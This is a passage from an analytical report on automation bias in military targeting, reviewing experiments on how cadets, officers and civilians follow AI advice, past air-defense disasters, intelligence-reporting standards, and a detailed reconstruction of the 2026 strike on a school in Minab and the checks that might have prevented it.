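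The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the trials analyzed, including those in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong in only about half the trials, so the chance of following it when it was wrong is about twice as high. The last row comes from a regression that covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The estimated rate is between 4.4 and 12.1 percent for cadets and between 15.0 and 21.3 percent for civilians. A commander who wants to know how often a cadet would accept the AI's mistake in this task should therefore use one in twelve rather than one in 26.

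The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the table's figure of 516 almost exactly matches the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice. If the table includes all those trials, it counts cadets as rejecting correct advice even when their first answer was correct, the AI agreed and they kept it.

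That would account for most of the 44 percent. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials. Cadets got 77 percent right in the practice rounds, so if they did as well in the easier rounds, the AI confirmed an answer they already had right in about 200 of those trials. They would have had only about 60 chances to correct a mistake, and they took about half of them. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. But the nearly identical figures of 44 and 45 percent don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice.

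Cadets also paid more attention than the matched civilians did to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 percent after advice from one still in testing. The civilians' rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the source was an AI or a human made no significant difference to cadets. The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the exact rates.

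Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested tool. But in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding to a claim they couldn't check. If someone tells officers like these that a tool is well tested when nobody has tested it in snow, the same habit will lead them to trust it too much there.

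### Why the cadets did better

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored 0.41 on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with it, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. The cadets were also more skeptical. Civilians who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

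In the regression, neither background in AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the result doesn't show that education protects officers from over-reliance. Military training might explain the difference between cadets and civilians, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The selection of cadets or how seriously they took the task might also explain it. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, hardly better than guessing, so many of them may have had little reason to prefer their own answer. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

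The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, while the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that most people still knew little about AI. Their argument is reasonable for the task but less convincing for attitudes toward AI. In addition, 72 percent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians.

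Cadets are also students, and the officers who approve strikes are decades older. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more, but notes that nobody knows whether the difference comes from age or generation. If it comes from age, today's cadets will grow more skeptical as they get older, and young analysts will keep trusting AI tools more than their commanders do.

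The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and participants always committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In a headquarters, the tool's label is usually already on the screen when the officer first looks, so the 8.3 percent figure may well be too low for real work.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected reliance on AI to follow the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

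The results fit that pattern. People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for people with the most. The peak was close to the average respondent's level of background, so the AI could sway a typical adult about as easily as anyone.

Half the advice was right, so the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer is a better sign of good judgment than how often people changed their answers. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been more selective about when to follow its advice, as well as more reluctant to change their answers.

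The upper end of the curve is based on few people, though, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study also compared different people instead of teaching anyone, so it doesn't show that a course would move an officer along the curve. If a course would do that, the worst place to stop is after a short introduction, which may give officers confidence without showing them where the tool fails.

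Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time. But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people changed their answer about 24 percent of the time, regardless of how well they had done in practice. A skilled officer may therefore question a machine's mistake but accept the same mistake from a colleague. This matters when an analyst passes on a tool's label without mentioning the tool.

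### Trust in intelligence and doubts about strikes

The best evidence on the views of more senior officers is *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a strong adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of human control and effect on casualties. The officers rated their trust in each technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

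Precision had a large effect on trust, which averaged 0.70 for the most precise AI, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more if humans kept some control over it, if it contributed to the mission, or if it operated under international regulation. This suggests that they weigh a tool's merits rather than accepting or rejecting all machines. When Lushenko showed them the same description twice, their answers matched 87 percent of the time.

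In Lushenko's experiment, trust was also higher for intelligence collection, at 0.68, than for strikes. The two are hard to separate in practice because commanders use intelligence to decide where to strike. An officer who would question a machine's recommendation to hit a warehouse might accept the machine's earlier label, "ammunition depot," as routine intelligence. The experiment measured stated trust in imaginary systems, so it can't show whether officers would do this.

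*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest military experiment so far. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He reports no evidence of automation bias.

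This is strong evidence that soldiers won't approve everything a computer proposes. But the experiment only compares reliance on a machine with reliance on human officers, and people can rely too much on both. If only 40 percent of strikes deserved approval, and participants approved 70 percent of those proposed by human officers and 60 percent of those proposed by the machine, the experiment would show aversion to the machine even though participants approved too many of its strikes. Determining whether they relied on it too much requires knowing which approvals were mistakes.

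Field reports also seem to conflict with the experiment. The paper, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, mentions reports that operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, a survey of individual attitudes would miss the most important decision, which commanders had made before any operator saw a name.

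### Labels that nobody used

An Australian experiment found neither over-reliance on AI nor much benefit from it. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers control a simulated remote gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 short videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. The stranger might be carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. Some videos had correct labels in the style of object-recognition software, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

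The labels made no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

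Confidence doesn't guarantee a correct decision, however. In one set of videos, trainees made far fewer correct decisions when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that trainees viewing the sharper version decided correctly about 93 percent of the time for the rifle and 29 percent for the camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistaken shootings, but the experiment found no clear sign that they did. With only 81 participants, it could have missed a moderate effect.

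A gunner watching a live picture can ignore a label, but a commander who receives the label in a summary without footage has no other information. The Australian result is therefore more relevant to an analyst reviewing video than to the officer who approves the strike.

### Time pressure

In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants had seven seconds instead of ten and saw less of the aircraft. They changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often. Both conditions changed together, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from time pressure. It also makes sense to take more advice when you can see less.

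The timing of advice may matter more. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people search for targets from a simulated drone in virtual reality. A marker on each object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it didn't, and participants had two and a half seconds to decide. One version of the AI showed its classification instantly, and the other showed it after a delay.

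| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| **People's accuracy when the AI was right** | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| **People's accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| **Combined accuracy of eight people when the AI was wrong** | 74% | 100% |

Baker and colleagues explain that the delay gave people time to form their own impression first. People who received wrong advice instantly were still right some of the time, so "blind compliance," the paper's term for their response, is too strong.

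The last row combines the answers of people who worked alone. With delayed advice, their mistakes differed enough for the group to correct them all. With instant advice, more of them made the same mistake, so adding people helped less. Eight reviewers who all start from the tool's label are therefore a weaker check than they appear.

The slower AI was also more accurate, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But if people follow accurate tools more readily, this should have made the slower AI's mistakes more persuasive rather than less. The figures are uncertain because the study had only 17 participants. Still, a headquarters could easily copy the idea by having an analyst record a first impression of the footage before the software shows its label. This would cause almost no delay when the footage shows a building that will still be there tomorrow.

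None of these experiments tested the time pressure a commander faces, such as having five minutes instead of an hour to decide whether to call an expert. They measured how people reacted to pictures over a few seconds, with no chance to ask for more information.

### Accurate tools, explanations and training

Officers in Lushenko's survey trusted precise tools more, which is reasonable but can lead to over-reliance. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In Rovira's earlier experiment with battlefield advice, wrong recommendations also did more harm when they came from the more reliable aid.

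This complacency usually does little harm while the tool stays accurate. Suppose a tool is right in 99 of 100 cases and its users catch only one in ten of its mistakes. Just under one error per 100 cases goes undetected. With a worse tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases, six errors go undetected even if its users catch 70 percent of its mistakes. But if snow reduces the better tool's accuracy to 70 percent and its users still catch only one mistake in ten, 27 errors per 100 cases go undetected.

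A staff could keep the better tool and practice with cases that the tool gets wrong, especially in conditions where its accuracy drops. The review's finding about varying accuracy suggests that this would keep people more alert, but if the planted errors are obvious, people might learn to spot only obvious errors.

Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information made participants as willing to approve strikes proposed by the system as those proposed by humans. The abstract describes this as reducing aversion and promoting more thoughtful evaluation. But approving more of the system's strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are valid, and a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which warns that some explanations, including overly simple ones, can increase misplaced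 trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

According to the same review, the most effective designs lead people to question the output and verify it independently. In the warehouse case, an analyst can check "Three trucks with military markings unloaded crates at 02:10" against linked footage, but would mostly have to trust "the model found a pattern typical of ammunition depots." People also mostly have to trust a confidence display when they have no other evidence to consult.

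Training can also teach people when not to override a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The pilots rely on the computer as a matter of procedure rather than personal trust. This approach suits a catapult launch, which repeats under known conditions, much better than it suits identifying a building in a town new to the tool.

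Kahn argues that armed forces are better placed than businesses to manage these risks because they can control how people use a system through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. But this control can also make over-reliance worse. If a standing order requires crews to accept a tool's classification, a skeptical operator may have no way to object.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two air-defense disasters show what can happen when crews rely too much or too little on a machine. Both involved partly automated weapons, not surveillance software, but in each case people had to decide what an object was before firing at it.

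Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how US troops hit a British Tornado jet with a Patriot missile on March 22, 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq. They had assumed the jet was an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Another Patriot later shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed three people and, according to Breaking Defense, were among only 11 Patriot launches.

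In 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system identified the plane correctly, while Dreslin and Baweja describe conflicting data. Both accounts can be true if the system had the right information but officers also heard wrong reports from their own crew.

| | Patriot, 2003 | *Vincennes*, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine's information** | Wrong: it took friendly aircraft for missiles | Largely right: an airliner, climbing |
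| **The crew's response** | Accepted it | Acted on their own mistaken picture |
| **Individuals** | Inadequate training to question the system | Misreading and false reports under extreme stress |
| **Software and interface** | Failures in tracking and in telling friend from foe | Main screens that did not show altitude |
| **Doctrine** | Practice favored the automatic settings | Firing without certain identification when a ship seemed in danger |

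Researchers disagree about which of these causes mattered most. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the effort to improve Patriot crews' vigilance after the shootdowns, emphasizes training. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work with the system. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." A human formally decides whether to fire, but a crew that can't recognize a wrong classification will nearly always confirm it.

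CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* puts more weight on organizations. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that forces can use the same technology differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. Any of these can create a bias toward the machine. Horowitz and Kahn likewise attribute the Patriot deaths to an error in an automated aid, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

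In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to both disasters, though he doesn't deny human error. He traces the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it.

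Ding is probably right about the malfunction. The software explains the false alarm better than training or doctrine does, because a vigilant crew cannot fix a classification program. But a crew could still have held fire after the program made its mistake. Hardly any Iraqi aircraft flew during the invasion, while the coalition flew thousands of missions, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. A crew trained to consider this base rate would have had good reason to doubt the machine, so training and doctrine explain why the false alarm led to a launch.

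The *Vincennes*'s interface deserves more of the blame than the phrase "human error" suggests. Officers watching the large screens depended on someone to read the airliner's altitude aloud from a smaller display. Under stress, crew members reported that the climbing plane was descending. A screen that showed altitude over time might have exposed the error without requiring anyone to trust the computer more.

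The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews all expected an attack, believed they had little time and fired. The Patriot crews accepted information that confirmed the danger they expected, while the *Vincennes* crew fired despite correct information that contradicted it. Too much trust in machines in one case and too little in the other therefore does not fully explain what happened. A staff that already suspects that a warehouse holds ammunition could likewise accept the label "depot" from a tool and explain away the label "bakery" from the same tool an hour later.

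## Getting analysts' and experts' knowledge to the commander

Sensors measure shape, heat, movement and radio signals, but only someone who knows the town may be able to tell a commander whether people use a warehouse as a depot or a bakery. A regional specialist can read the sign over the door and knows that Iranian schools are normally open on Saturdays. A technician may know that a camera has shown false hot spots since its last repair. The person who maintains a database may know which entries nobody has looked at for years.

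Many of these analysts and experts work outside the targeting staff and don't know that a decision is pending. A headquarters therefore needs a way to recognize when to call them, preferably one that works even when the AI tool reports high confidence.

### Signs that should prompt a call

| Sign | What could be wrong | Whom to ask, and what |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | The place has changed since anyone last looked | An imagery analyst: what does a picture from this month show? |
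| **A single source** | Nothing else would expose that source's mistake | An analyst who works with other sources: does anything there disagree? |
| **A question of intent** | No sensor measures it | A specialist on the enemy: what else would explain this behavior? |
| **An unusual site** | The tool has seen few like it, or soldiers and civilians share it | A regional specialist: who uses this place, and when? |
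| **Grave consequences** | Even a small chance of error matters | Someone outside the targeting staff: what would we see if this were wrong? |

These signs are based on how tools fail, not on a trial that compared them. Software can detect the first two by checking dates and counting sources. A person has to check for the others, although a map can show whether a target is next to houses.

In the opening hours of a war, almost every strike has grave consequences, so a commander who relied on that sign alone would refer almost every case to the experts. A more workable rule might require the commander to call an expert before approving a strike that could kill civilians if the case also shows one of the other signs. When the target is a building, waiting usually does little harm, as in the ammunition-store calculation.

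When an expert volunteers an objection, it has to go into the record that targeting staff use, because even a correct objection won't help if they don't see it.

### Separate evidence

An expert who works from the same file as the tool will mostly confirm what is in it. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a wrong entry. If four reviewers each had separate evidence, such as a new image, a business directory, an intercepted call and a former resident's account, they would all miss the error about one time in sixteen. But if all four read the same old description, and nothing in it reveals the error, the last three reviews add nothing.

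The number of reports does not reliably show how many independent sources there are. If a tool's summary, an analyst's brief and an allied report all trace back to one informant, the staff has one source. The staff can check by asking who observed the fact and when.

That question also applies to experts' memories. Someone who left the Iranian town of Minab in 2010 would have remembered a single military compound where a school later stood behind its own wall. They could have sincerely confirmed a database entry that was years out of date.

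The staff should also word the request neutrally, asking "What is this building used for?" rather than "Is this the naval base?", which reveals the answer they expect. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, warn about anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. In their example, an AI-based report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers stay alarmed even after human analysts judge the risk to be lower. Experts, like analysts reviewing footage, should therefore answer before they see the tool's conclusion.

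### The Turing Institute study

Hughes and colleagues did their study for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for British ministers, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it to find out how analysts should tell senior officials about conclusions that rest partly on AI.

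Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government worked through an invented threat to an election, using results from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

The decision-makers generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They were also more willing to trust an AI-based finding when non-AI sources they could interpret agreed with it.

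Both attitudes are sensible, but either could mislead a commander. The first matches Pfaff's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. "This building belongs to the navy" is a claim about what exists, the kind officials found easier to trust, but a claim like it was wrong in Minab. Agreement from a human source also means little if the tool took its answer from that source's old report.

#### Layered reports and short briefings

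Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting in layers. The main assessment stays readable for people without technical training, and those who want more can request details of the system's performance and limitations. For the warehouse, the top layer might be "probably an ammunition depot, but nobody has confirmed its use since 2019." The next layer might give the tool's accuracy on warehouses and the dates of its images.

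Presenting the information in layers suits readers with different levels of knowledge, which varied greatly among the officials in the study. But a busy reader may never open the second layer, so any limitation that could change the decision belongs in the first. Other limitations can be provided on request.

They also propose short, optional expert briefings immediately before meetings where an important decision rests on AI-based intelligence. The experts would explain the key technical details and limitations and give officials time to consider the confidence ratings. The UK government could draw these experts from its network of scientific advisers.

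A military version of the briefing could be as short as five minutes with the imagery analyst and a regional specialist before a commander approves the first day's targets. There is a case for making it compulsory at that point, because an overconfident commander is the most likely to decline it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that briefings may eventually become unnecessary as decision-makers grow more comfortable with AI. Measured performance in current conditions seems a better reason to stop them, since people can grow comfortable with a tool without learning where it fails.

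Other recommendations include training analysts and decision-makers, and formally accrediting AI systems used in intelligence analysis. Accreditation would cover robustness, security, transparency and a record of known biases, but each organization would still check whether a system suited its own problem.

#### Limits of the study

The study deliberately excluded operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to strike a particular building. Ministers discussing an election threat may have days and a room full of advisers, while a commander on the first night of a war has neither. Because the classifier was fictional, the exercise couldn't show whether officials trusted good outputs more than bad ones.

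Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have behaved more carefully because researchers were watching. Sixteen officials are too few to estimate how common an attitude is, and AI has improved a great deal since January 2024. The study is more useful for its well-informed proposals than for measuring how commanders behave.

### What intelligence standards require

Britain's current standards for intelligence analysis grew out of a failure to pass doubts upward. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgments about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. The government responded by creating the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that sets standards for analysts. Under its Common Analytical Standards, analysis should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous,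 objective and timely.

Analysts also use a "probability yardstick," which ties words to ranges of probability. On this scale "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent, so readers know it doesn't mean near certainty. Analysts rate their confidence in the judgment separately. A tool's score of 72 percent would count as "likely" only if someone has established that the score is calibrated.

According to Hughes and colleagues, these standards count both for and against AI. Analysts who refuse to use it may miss patterns in data that no human could read, which would make their work less "comprehensive," but those who rely on an opaque model may struggle to make their work "auditable." The intelligence organization that produces the assessment remains responsible for evaluating accuracy and error rates.

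The British standards had no agreed wording for AI-related caveats in April 2024. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the office develop some, and asked for guidance on when an assessment should disclose its use of AI. A reasonable threshold would be to disclose it when an error in the AI's contribution would change the conclusion. A commander should know if software alone identified the building, but doesn't need a warning that software translated a routine document.

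US Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, sets similar general standards. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions. These requirements would cover an AI tool as one of the methods, although the directive came before today's systems.

However, standards for written assessments don't automatically apply to entries in a targeting database. An entry may contain only a name, a category and coordinates, which leaves an analyst nowhere to write "likely." The Minab strike seems to have started with such an entry.

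### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the base.

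The change of use was visible in satellite images and online. Livingstone reported an Amnesty International analysis of the images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website and its other traces online.

#### What officials have confirmed

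The Pentagon had published no findings as of November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting.

The military has also confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in the Iran campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). That confirmation does not establish whether AI played a role in this strike.

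President Trump at first blamed Iran for the Minab strike. He later told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible," but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

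#### What the press has reported

Everything else about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from the press, mostly from anonymous officials. The Associated Press (2026) cited an anonymous official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* that by March 11, a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation.

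The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that investigators did not yet know why the military had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it.

In June, Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported that an intelligence analyst studying possible targets had noticed that part of the supposed naval base was now a school. One source dated the analyst's note to 2019. But the analyst had entered it in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, and it never reached commanders. Others reviewed the site repeatedly in later years without correcting the database. A Russian site translated Manson's report as *Обо всем знали* (2026) and credited it to The Wall Street Journal.

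Manson also described how at least two systems in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to the official database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies on people typing in changes. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

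CNN reported in July that senior commanders had received warnings about the age of the intelligence and bypassed them. Two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the software used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence.

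*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarizes in detail a longer investigation that Bloomberg published in September. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, leaving staff much less time to finalize targets than in past conflicts. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

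The headline of that newsletter overstates its contents. According to the newsletter, investigators described several failures that compounded one another, including outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI.

#### The number of dead

| Account | Children | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Bowman and colleagues, March** | Not stated | At least 165 |
| **Livingstone, March, citing UN and Iranian officials** | More than 100 under age 12 | At least 168 |
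| **Manson, June** | 120 | Almost 200 |
| **Iranian state media, cited by Cohen in July** | 168 | 182 |
| **Bloomberg, September, cited by Erfan** | At least 123 | More than 150 |
| **UN mission, cited by EconoTimes** | Not stated | 157 |

The number 168 appears once as the number of children and once as the minimum number of people killed, so at least one account may have confused the two. The lower figures for children, 120 and 123, are close. These differences don't affect the question of how the school became a target.

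### Maven's role in the strike

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This could mean that Maven found the building in new imagery and proposed it as a military site, or that it took an existing entry from the database and ranked it for attack. The AI would have misidentified the building only in the first case.

The available evidence favors the second. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance. It had probably been on a list that Central Command built up over decades. The officials said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets.

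Maven also includes Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story republished in the Oman Observer, says that Claude does not directly create targets. Both reports can be true if "suggested" means that the software selected or ranked entries that people had created.

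Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It is fair for Palantir to deny responsibility for the data, since the government maintains the database. But if some staff expected Maven to find bad intelligence, and Palantir, its developer, didn't consider that its job, the check they expected may not have existed.

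David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, given how US targeting works, but this was his opinion, not an inquiry's finding. Even if he is right, the officer may have approved a list of names and coordinates with no sign that one of the targets was a school.

### Bad records, over-reliance or too few people

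The case for blaming the database is strong. The false entry was older than the war and AI apparently played no part in it, so a staff working without AI could have copied it into a target folder. Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

Bad records don't explain everything, because an old entry does harm only when someone uses it without checking. A lack of information may not have been the main problem either. Staff reportedly used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. Erfan's summary describes a 2018 satellite image that already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. If both details are right, the images on file may also have shown a school, while people relied on the label without looking closely at them.

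Over-reliance on AI would explain why nobody looked. Assuming that nothing was wrong because Maven had flagged no problem would be a typical error of omission. Maven's speed may also have contributed by letting a headquarters process more targets than its people could examine.

By contrast, if CNN's account is right and commanders bypassed a software warning that the intelligence was old, they gave a machine's correct advice too little weight. The accounts could both be true if staff relied on Maven to find specific contradictions while commanders dismissed more general alerts about age. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, it wouldn't have singled out the school, and people may have come to treat it as routine. The published reports don't give the number of alerts, so this explanation is a guess.

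Staff cuts are the other possible cause. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon's civilian-harm program, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's investigation found that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

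The cut could have greatly reduced the time available to check each target. If ten people had each worked two twelve-hour shifts to review 1,000 targets, they would have had about 14 minutes per target, enough for a map search and a look at a recent image, while one person would have had less than a minute and a half.

But the error also went uncorrected when there were more people. The analyst wrote the note in 2019, and reviewers repeatedly missed the change afterward, including, it seems, in years when the civilian-harm program existed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. The shortage of skilled people therefore began before the 2025 cuts, which removed one of the remaining chances to catch the mistake.

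The database failure best explains why the school was on the list, and skipped verification why it stayed there. Haste, staff cuts and misplaced expectations of Maven are plausible reasons verification was skipped. The public evidence indicates that AI made the process faster and did not catch an error that people had made. There is no good evidence that AI misidentified the school.

### The check that could have stopped the strike

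Central Command could most realistically have prevented the strike by rechecking the old entry before approving it. According to the New York Times report in the Oman Observer, officers were already supposed to update old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite pictures.

A former senior defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate a building years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that once it is in the database, it may go unreviewed until the military considers a strike. The check before a strike matters so much because it may be the first chance to notice several years of change.

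Albergotti's sources said human reviewers would have looked at the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images. But comparing the images is a good way to find anomalies, so it is unhelpful to wait for one before doing it. A date in the record could have triggered the comparison even if no reviewer had suspected a problem.

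The same problem affects formal vetting, which is optional and meant for targets that already seem doubtful. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it requested formal vetting.

The case had at least three signs that should prompt a call: the data was old, the site lay beside a base it had once belonged to, and a mistake could kill many people. A regional analyst who searched for the site in Persian would have found evidence from outside the military's database. Even the Iranian business listings showed a school, according to the Reuters findings that Albergotti cites.

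The main objection is time. When US intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets in North Korea in 2017, the most important ones took more than a year, according to Manson. But that work included collecting new imagery and other intelligence, and a basic check of what a building is used for is much quicker. If we assume 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for about 21 people. Difficult sites would take longer, but staff could have set those aside while the other targets went ahead.

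The US also chose when to start the war, and a building can't move. It might have lost some surprise by leaving the doubtful sites out of the first day's strikes, since people and equipment could have left the base. It's hard to see how that loss would have outweighed the value of a quick look at one building beside the base.

Connecting the analyst's tool to the database in 2019 would have been even better, because no one would have needed to rediscover the school under pressure. A commander in February 2026 couldn't go back and do that, but could have required every old entry to have a recent image and a named reviewer before approval.

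### Changes at Central Command

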